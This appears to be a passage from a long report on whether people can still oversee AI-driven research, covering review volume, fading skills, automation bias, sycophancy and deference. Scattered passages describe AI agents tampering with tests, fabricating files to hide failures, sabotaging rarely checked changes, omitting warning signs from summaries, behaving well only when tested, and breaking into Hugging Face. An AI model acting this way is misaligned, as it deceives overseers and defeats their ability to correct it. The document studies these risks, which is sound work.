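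Nobody has comparable trend data for choosing problems, so it is hard to say how long people will stay better at it than AI systems. Anthropic suggests that taste may be like explaining jokes, which AI systems couldn't do at first but later learned. TasteVal makes this more plausible for designing experiments, but TASTE gives little evidence of it for choosing between safety projects.

### From approving each action to managing by exception

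A person can keep a job while doing much less of it. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption", a scale of how teams hand work over to agents. rentierdigital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a blog post, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the steps roughly as follows:

| Step | The agents | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0, gated | Touch nothing important | Does the work |
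| 1, assisted | One agent works alongside | Makes every decision |
| 2, parallel | Five to ten work at once | Coordinates them |
| 3, supervised autonomy | Agents review one another's work | Steps in for exceptions |
| 4, AI-native | Hundreds or thousands, most of them started by Claude | States the intent and watches for exceptions |

Cherny wrote that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar change in software engineering generally, from steering one agent to "management by exception", in which people mostly step in when something goes wrong.

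The important change under management by exception is that work goes ahead unless a person steps in, rather than waiting for a person to approve each action.

Invented figures can show what this does to a working day. An engineer looks after the text a company trains its models on. Under the older arrangement, the engineer runs five agents, each proposing eight changes a day. At ten minutes each, reading all forty takes six hours and forty minutes. One change would filter out a surprising number of medical articles. The engineer asks why, gets a poor answer and rejects the change. No new changes go in while the engineer is at lunch.

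A year later the same engineer starts the day by giving 500 agents a goal, such as removing duplicate text without losing rare languages. At the same rate per agent, they propose 4,000 changes. Reviewing agents pass 3,960 and flag the other 40. The engineer reads those 40, which again takes six hours and 40 minutes, and may feel just as busy and in charge. But the engineer now decides on 1% of the changes instead of all of them, and the reviewing agents choose which 1%, so the engineer never sees the medical filter if they pass it.

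Cherny's accounts of his work suggest a similar change within a few months. InfoQ (2026) reported that in January 2026 Claude tested each of his changes to Claude Code's web version in a browser until it worked, which left his team to concentrate on steering and on reading the code. By June he was managing a few hundred agents on the morning of a talk, and on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that in most Claude Code sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting". Cherny built Claude Code and is probably an extreme user of it. OpenAI's researchers were still more involved, stepping in at least once during most of their agents' longer successful tasks.

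### Whether headcount would fall

A company could automate much of its work without losing any staff. Chan and colleagues expect that automation might lead companies to use fewer researchers, but companies have good reasons to keep them. When one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts limit how fast the whole can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people do a tenth of the work and AI makes the other nine tenths instant, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. To go faster, the company has to automate the last tenth or hire more people to do it. Anthropic has already found that human code review slows it down, and its guide to software development with AI, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, says that planning, testing and deployment also still run at human speed.

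Agents also do work that nobody would have hired a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

Saving on wages may be a weaker reason to cut staff than it appears. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, or about $950 for an eight-hour day. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each use more than $7,000 of computing a day at public prices. A researcher paid $950 a day would cover that wage by making $7,000 of computing about 14% more productive. This argument fails once an AI directs the computing better than the person does, as Opus 5.5 already did on TasteVal's narrow tasks.

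AI is also still better at tasks than at whole jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Globaia's summary of METR's study at Anthropic, most of the speed-up there came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Cherny expects automation in general to cause major job losses, but Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* reports that he also expects new jobs.

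Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how much people decide. If the company in the example hired a second engineer, people would read 2% of the changes instead of 1%. If it then doubled its agents, the share would fall back to 1%, even though the company would have twice as many engineers as when one person read everything. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time and how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions.

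## How much of the AI work people can understand

A person who reviews a change to an AI system needs to understand the change or have another way to tell whether it is sound. Understanding a piece of work means being able to explain, without AI help, what it does, why its maker did it that way and how it could fail. Staff at a heavily automated AI developer could fail to understand the work because there is too much to read, it is too hard to follow, or they have lost the skill to follow it.

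A company can hire readers or check random samples when there is too much work to read, and it can make people practise when their skills are fading. Neither remedy helps with work that a skilled reader could not understand even with plenty of time. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that difficult, and simple arithmetic supports this view.

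### Too much to read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares how much automated researchers might write with how much people could read. Lermen assumes 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, for a total of nearly 10¹² tokens a day. The comparison is with 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, which averages about 10⁸ words a day for the whole group. The agents would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

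The gap is larger in the earlier example of a company with 300 employees and 300,000 agents. If a token is about three quarters of a word, each employee can read about 114,000 tokens a day on Lermen's schedule.

| | Lermen's example | 300 staff, fast agents | 300 staff, slower agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Agents | 10,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Tokens per agent per second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
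| Tokens written per day | 860 billion | 26 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens people can read per day | 114 million | 34 million | 34 million |
| Share people can read | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

If the agents are fast, the staff can read only a tiny share of their output, equivalent to one word from a text longer than *War and Peace*. If the agents produce 50 tokens a second, the share is twenty times as large but still tiny. The slower speed may be more realistic, because agents spend some of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

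Hiring can't close this gap, because a single fast agent writes about 750 times as much as one person can read. Even with one employee for every agent, the staff could read only one token in 750, or one in 38 with slower agents. Even at OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who did nothing but read could cover only about one token in 28 if the agents wrote 50 tokens per second while running.

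None of this depends on the work being difficult. The agents could be writing shopping lists.

Much of what agents write isn't worth reading, including abandoned drafts, routine commands and reasoning that led nowhere. If only 1% of the tokens mattered, the 300 employees could read one in 7,500 of the important tokens from fast agents, or about one in 380 from slower ones. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable pace for ordinary prose, and people check code and experiments much more slowly.

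Lermen expects the gap in the original example to grow to about a million to one by 2030, because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. This projection assumes that agents multiply as fast as computing capacity and that nobody hires more readers. If capacity doubled only every nine months, the gap would still grow about fortyfold.

### More code, about the same attention

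Programmers and their AI agents recorded roughly one billion changes in 2025, or about 19 million a week, on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Bodkin and colleagues studied how human review had changed in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no use of AI agents, with the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, but their comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. On changes with detectable AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate.

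Reviewers seem to have spread a fairly fixed amount of attention over more code. Nearly three times as much code, with 36% to 46% as many comments per line, gives about the same total number of comments as before, or slightly more. This calculation is rough because the growth figure describes regular contributors, while the comment rates come from a wider set of changes.

People paid the least attention to the 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. They reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. Among projects that stayed active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. People commented on specific lines in only 3% to 7% of these accounts' changes.

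Fewer comments doesn't necessarily mean worse review, because the code may have improved or automated reviewers may have caught the small faults first. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. Comments also fell sharply where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, so either they missed much of the AI use or something else contributed to the fall. Public projects may also differ from an AI company's private code.

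Evidence from inside the companies is mostly remarks by individuals, several of which Bodkin and colleagues collected. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thought human researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. People had still been reading the code only one or one and a half model generations earlier, roon thought. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

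Remarks from three people can't show what is normal among thousands, and Boris Cherny's team at Anthropic was still reading its code in January 2026. But there is a reason to believe the three speakers, because their remarks make them look less in control of their work.

The volume of AI activity has also hampered people when something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that a researcher who analysed the incident concluded that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without using more AI.

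### Work that is too hard to follow

People might never understand some of the AI work, however long they had. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a case in which an AI system explains itself fully and people still can't understand the explanation. In principle, a programmer could turn any neural network into an enormous list of "if" statements. A person could read every line and still have no idea why the network behaves as it does, because they would have to keep too many simple facts in mind at once.

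Understanding an algorithm takes less ability than inventing one, so a researcher can often follow an idea that only a better researcher would have had. AI systems can therefore become somewhat better than people at research before people stop understanding their work. Yampolskiy thinks that even understanding could eventually require more intelligence than any person has.

There is little evidence that AI research had reached that stage by late 2026. Nobody could fully explain a large trained network's behavior even when people wrote all the code, so this gap predates automation. A fair test of comprehension would cover things people used to understand, such as an experiment's design, the code that ran it and the reasons for changing it.

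Reasoning that people can't read is a more immediate problem. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words before they act, and their developers check it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this to keep getting harder. Fortune reports his warning that one of the main ways of checking whether models follow their users' intentions is becoming less effective. Lermen points to real experiments with models that reason in numbers, as OpenBrain's later models do. An automated researcher might adopt such methods on its own to improve efficiency, which could leave people unable to read the reasoning however much time they had.

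### Skills that fade or never form

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms, that automation can make a supervisor's job harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle the failures, which require the most skill, but those people no longer practise. Bainbridge also noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors never acquire. Most senior AI researchers in 2026 likewise learned their trade before agents could do the work.

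*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how using AI affects learning a new skill. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two small jobs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and didn't finish the jobs significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying for supervision, which consists largely of finding errors.

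How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants let it do all the coding and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Two others had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the more curious people may have learned more whatever method they used.

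The trial lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would do more harm, because people can use them without thinking through a series of questions. Anthropic, where the research took place, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI did better at every level of experience. The trial shows that AI can stop people learning something new, but it doesn't show how quickly experts forget what they already know.

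Some people learn more with AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. About 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had picked up new skills. These are self-reports, not test results, and someone who can produce something new with AI may not be able to explain it without AI.

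A company can also lose knowledge that its staff used to share. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 because agents had become good at this kind of help, and one team stopped holding sessions. This saves time, but experienced staff may hear less about what is breaking, and newer staff lose a chance to watch someone fix it.

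### How much understanding is enough

A supervisor needs only some of the skills of the person who once did the job. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) try to define the minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A supervisor above the threshold can find faults in work that looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Great skill at one of these can't make up for being unable to do another. A supervisor below the threshold can still approve the work but has no basis for deciding whether to, which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight".

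The standard requires a programmer to know what the code assumes and how it could fail, but not to remember the exact commands of a language. Falling short of it is different from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, because a programmer may distrust the AI and still be unable to say what is wrong with its code.

Lin and colleagues propose testing whether staff understand the work without AI help, for example by planting a bug and asking the programmer to find the cause. They see it as a sign of failure if staff can respond to a fault only by handing it back to the AI. Bodkin and colleagues want to turn such tests into formal comprehension audits.

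Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. During routine work, the AI makes up for whatever its supervisors have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. A more accurate AI could make this worse, because people would get less practice at correcting it. The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues have not measured the point at which oversight collapses for any job. Supervisors might instead decline gradually, failing first on the hardest cases, which would give a company more warning.

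Even staff well above the threshold can't supervise work they never see. An engineer who can diagnose every planted bug might still have time to read only one change in a thousand.

### No executive reads everything either

Leaders of large organisations already leave most of their staff's work unread. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees who each write 2,000 words a day in code, messages and reports. A chief executive who reads for four hours a day can read about 60,000 words, or one in every 3,300. Companies of this size can be well run, so unread work doesn't by itself mean that leaders have lost control.

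The chief executive can manage this way partly because nearly every piece of work has someone else in the company who understands it. If a product fails, the executive can ask the engineer who designed it why, and then ask another engineer whether the explanation makes sense. At a heavily automated developer, perhaps no human ever understood the design.

Executives also benefit when their subordinates are independent of one another. A finance director who wants to hide a loss has to get past accountants, auditors and colleagues who might want the director's job. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all ten will miss it 20% of the time, and adding more copies won't lower that rate.

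A company can make copies somewhat more independent by giving them different information and preventing them from communicating with each other, as OpenBrain does when it questions isolated versions of Agent-4. It could also use reviewers built on another developer's model, as long as that model doesn't have the same fault.

A company might know how often its AI workers succeed better than it knows this about its human employees, because copies of a model can complete a million tasks in a week, while a person may take a decade to build a track record. But the record covers only tasks whose results someone could check, and a new model may not deserve the old one's reputation. A misaligned model would also have good reason to do excellent work until it could gain something by cheating.

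People are most likely to keep understanding the results they can check. A chief executive doesn't have to understand an engine to see that the car won't start, and an AI company can measure whether a new training method makes models better at mathematics. Agents sometimes tamper with tests to get a better score, so Lermen's claim that models can't fake this kind of high performance is too strong. But people can guard against tampering by keeping some of the tests out of the agents' reach.

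Alignment research often lacks such a score, and a model that recognises an honesty test can behave well only while it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model suspected a test, though the model said so in only about 1%. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

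### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can reliably check work they don't understand. Suppose an AI writes a proof 100,000 lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If every step does, the theorem is true, even if no human follows the argument or the AI was trying to deceive someone.

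People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to be sure that the AI proved what they asked for. They also have to check that it added no convenient assumptions, and they have to trust the kernel. But this may mean reading a few pages instead of 100,000 lines, and the amount barely grows as the proof gets longer.

Some AI research resembles this. An engineer who wants a faster version of a program can sometimes get a proof that it always gives the same answers as the old one. Most of the work has no such guarantee, because the important claims are about how a trained model will behave. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its developers" as a precise mathematical statement, so a kernel would have nothing to check. Experiments can provide evidence for the claim, but a person then has to understand them well enough to judge whether they were the right experiments,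 whether the agents ran them properly and whether the results will still hold for a more capable model.

### Summaries written by the systems under supervision

When people can't read the work, they read summaries. Executives get theirs from other people, but the staff of a heavily automated developer would get most of theirs from AI systems, because no human could read enough to write them. Lermen therefore expects oversight to depend on compression. Google DeepMind has proposed one form of it, in which AI monitors that use little compute pass uncertain cases to more capable ones.

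With 300 staff and 300,000 fast agents, the summaries would have to be about 750,000 times shorter than the work. If an AI can shorten a text a hundredfold and keep what matters, this takes about three rounds of summarizing. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping a particular warning sign, the sign reaches a person 73% of the time. This assumes that omissions are honest mistakes, but a misaligned system could leave the sign out every time without writing anything false.

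*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. An executive who doubts a report about a factory can visit it, but when a researcher who doubts an AI's summary asks for more detail, that detail may come from the same model. It may also be very persuasive because, as Yampolskiy points out, an AI could fit its explanation to what a particular listener knows and is likely to miss.

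People can keep some independence by reading a little of the original work, if they choose it themselves. If 1% of all changes are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many changes there are in total. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of reading, which even a small staff could manage every week. Sampling therefore works well for common faults, even when there are too many changes to read, but poorly for rare ones. If just one of 300,000 changes is sabotage, the same sample has a one in a thousand chance of including it, and the reader would still have to recognise it.

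## Why expert researchers come to defer to AI output

Staff who can read only a small sample of the AI systems' work have to take the rest on trust. This deference is often sensible, and it is warranted when a person knows the system is more reliable than they are on that kind of question. People defer to calculators, for example, because calculators multiply better than they do.

Two worse habits, complacency and automation bias, can look the same from outside. Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means either following a machine against the evidence or missing problems it does not flag. The two overlap because someone who has stopped checking will also miss those problems.

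Warranted deference, automation bias and complacency would all appear in the company's records as the same approval. If a system is right 99% of the time and a reviewer has only a vague sense that something is off, deferring is probably warranted. If the reviewer has run the code and watched it fail, deferring is automation bias, because the 99% describes the average output and the reviewer now has evidence about this one. A reviewer who approves the work without opening it is complacent.

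### One good objection in eight

Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 changes and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong changes but also objects to 5% of the sound ones. That makes 70 correct objections and 495 mistaken ones, so about one objection in eight is correct.

The same reviewer would have looked much better beside a worse system:

| Share of AI work that is wrong | Correct objections per 10,000 changes | Mistaken objections | Share of objections that are correct |
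|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to find, and the amount of sound work they could object to by mistake rises slightly.

At forty changes a day, this reviewer makes about two mistaken objections every day and a correct one every three or four days. Each mistaken objection delays sound work, and the AI can usually explain at once why the work was sound. After losing seven out of eight arguments for several months, a reasonable person will object only when very sure, and may eventually stop. Stopping avoids 495 pointless arguments but also lets through the 70 errors the reviewer used to catch.

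Whether the reviewer should stop objecting depends on what happens after an objection. If the reviewer's own inferior version replaces the AI's work, the company could end up with 525 bad changes instead of 100, made up of 30 errors the reviewer missed and 495 sound changes the reviewer spoiled. If an objection only triggers a second check, the company runs about eight checks for each error it finds. At an hour per check, that is worth doing to catch an error that would have ruined a month-long training run, but not one that would have mislabelled a chart.

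### What a good record covers

If a system gets 1,000 checked tasks right in a row, a statistician can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such tasks is below 0.3%, but that bound doesn't extend to other kinds of tasks. Suppose an AI gets 99% of 9,000 tasks right where people can check the results, and 60% of another 1,000 where nobody can. Its visible record is 99%, but about four fifths of its mistakes are in the work that nobody can check. At an AI company, such work would include much of the research into whether models are honest.

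A record is even less useful if the system errs on purpose. If a system sabotages one change in 10,000, its record will accurately show that it is right 99.99% of the time. The reviewer's 70% catch rate would no longer apply either, because it came from unintentional mistakes, which occur wherever the work is hard. A saboteur could choose the places this reviewer rarely looks. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe tests in which agents that couldn't finish their tasks hid this by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. That is far from planning a takeover, but a reviewer who relied on the agents' reports would have counted the failures as successes.

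People tend to extend trust from one kind of task to another, as OpenBrain's staff did with Agent-3. Lermen expects people to double-check an AI researcher's outputs less after the first few rounds hold up, and expects this to happen faster than in other automated work because research is hard to spot-check. False alarms from systems meant to detect scheming models could also make people less vigilant.

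### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used automated aids in simulated flight. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students, who kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave them instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

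The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

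The students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. In a later test, Skitka gave 70 students a written description of an emergency in which an aircraft's computer and its gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, and told them exactly how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had failed to check the gauges at all, rather than weighing them and rejecting them.

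The students didn't check the gauges, even though the gauges were perfectly accurate and on the same screen. This is a bad sign for an AI company, where a researcher who doubts an AI's analysis may have to spend days rerunning the experiment to get much less reliable evidence.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that both experts and beginners become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A person overseeing hundreds of agents is in that position all day. According to slides published by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits while it works and greater trouble when it fails.

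### Doctors with language models

The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can test experts on cases with known answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could revise their own.

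The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The citations strongly affected when they gave way. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started out right, the doctor stood firm in 23 of 25 cases where the sources seemed not to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where a source did seem to support it. The numbers are small, but the gap is very large. The doctors were examining the evidence, as careful reviewers should, but the AI had supplied that evidence.

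A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, 44 of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors who were given flawed suggestions would have done better with none.

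Harm can be rare when the system is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted assessments, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists went from right to wrong in 32, and they clearly adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of those. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which studied real consultations, the researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. That counts against wholesale copying, though the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the doctors already thought.

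People also seem poor at judging whether AI has changed their minds for the better, even when they can tell that it has changed them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did.

None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and the evidence on programmers and scientists is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The psychologist Crockett warns in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) that some scientists treat language models as oracles that can extract objective truth from the literature. Crockett calls this an illusion, because the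 models reflect the views of their engineers and of the people represented in their training data. Crockett's paper is an essay, not an experiment, and people who build language models probably know the models' weaknesses better than most scientists do.

### Whether expertise, training or accountability helps

Expertise helps, but much less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

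| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted the AI's wrong answers more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred on more than half of them. Users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that failed on 12 of 40 cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice. The ease of earning trust carries over better, because ten good answers were enough and an AI doing research could supply ten thousand.

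Simple warnings do little to stop people deferring to automation. In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested students alone and in pairs. Adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or ordering students to verify each one made no significant difference. Students who were taught the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training. But the training made no difference to how many events they missed when the aid failed to report them. That matters at an AI company because an agent's report is more likely to leave out a problem than to contain an obviously wrong instruction.

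Explanations from the AI don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

The evidence that accountability makes people check automation more carefully is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance in a flight simulator, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mosier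 as evidence that people verify more when they see themselves as accountable, and hope that audits would have this effect on AI researchers. The result with the pilots suggests that a company can't make people feel accountable just by announcing that they are responsible.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This should stop reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer, and it leaves a record of who thought what. It is worth doing, but the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' trial did this and still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to back the AI. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the AI's work. If planted errors raised the share of bad work from 1% to 10%, the share of objections that are correct would rise from one in eight to about three in five, and reviewers would have a reason to keep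 objecting.

### Models that agree with their users

Language models often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models endorsed users' behavior more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted those models more. In another study, of real conversations with Claude, users favorably rated some conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

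Flattery leads to deference because the flatterer's agreement looks like a second opinion. Suppose a researcher is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions about which experiment will work. If an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees, the chance that the researcher is right rises to 93%. If the adviser always agrees, it stays at 60%. A researcher who can't tell these advisers apart will become far too confident, and will come to value the flatterer's judgment on other matters too.

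Training can make this worse. Developers often train models on people's approval, and tired reviewers approve work quickly. If the company counts those approvals as successes, its models can learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then check even less, and their approvals train the next model. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but have not measured it. The loop would be especially short at an AI developer, where the people who approve an agent's work may also be the ones whose approvals train its successor.

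### Pressures inside an AI company

People who have to keep clicking to let an agent continue eventually stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Hospitals and airlines have the same problem, but an AI company has further reasons to let it happen.

One reason experts defer is pressure to work quickly. An objection causes an immediate delay, and everyone can see who caused it, whereas a flaw that a reviewer missed may not appear for months, and by then nobody may be able to trace it to one approval. If the company also measures its staff by how much they produce, careful reviewers look slow. Competition adds to the pressure, because managers can say that a rival is releasing its next model while the reviewer rereads an experiment. The staff of a company that believes it is in a race may defer to AI without trusting it much, because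 checking takes time they don't have. The OpenAI researcher who saw no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's work seemed to be describing this kind of deference.

The staff also built the system, so its successes are partly theirs, and if it proves untrustworthy, some of their own work does too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee output whose approval would benefit them. An AI company would find that rule very hard to follow, because nearly everyone who understands the work benefits when it goes ahead.

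Pride can also make researchers less willing to defer. People who have spent a decade becoming good at research don't enjoy being told that a machine does it better, and some will resist longer than the evidence justifies.

### The case for deferring

Experts often trust AI too little. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate. It also reports that highly trained experts did this most. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, not significantly different from the 74% scored by those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical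 AI* calls this result sobering for those who expect people and AI to do best together.

According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a later trial, from 2025, made better treatment decisions with GPT-4, though they took longer, and doctors in a 2026 trial made better diagnoses with AI. But the doctor and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also reports, reached much the same conclusion.

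In Chanda and colleagues' trial, doctors who used their own judgment about when to accept the AI's answers were right 82.6% of the time. The AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers. But the doctor, the AI or both were right in about 94% of cases, so doctors who knew exactly when to defer would have done better still. Their own judgment was useful in some cases, but they couldn't reliably tell which ones.

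Staff who overrule AI agents with better judgment than their own will usually do harm, as OpenBrain's micromanagers did, at least when the work has a reliable score. A company that insisted on human judgment when making a program run faster, for example, would get worse programs. But the medical results don't show that a company should defer to an AI about whether that AI is safe, because they come from questions with known answers and from systems that had no reason to deceive anyone.

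To defer safely, the company would have to know how often the system is right on the particular kind of question being asked, based on tests that the system did not design or grade. It would also need to know how bad the rare failures could be, because a system that is right 99.9% of the time may be fine for fixing bugs and far too risky for deciding what the next model should value. Finally, it would need evidence that the errors are unintentional and not concentrated where nobody checks. The first requirement is ordinary measurement, and AI companies already do a good deal of it. The last is the alignment problem itself, so a company that defers to its AI researchers on alignment is relying on the alignment it has asked them to establish.

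## Authority on paper and blame in practice

People who defer to AI agents all day may still have the formal right to overrule them. A company could have a human sign every change to its models, but the signers' authority would be only nominal if none of them could explain what they had signed.

### Four things that usually go together

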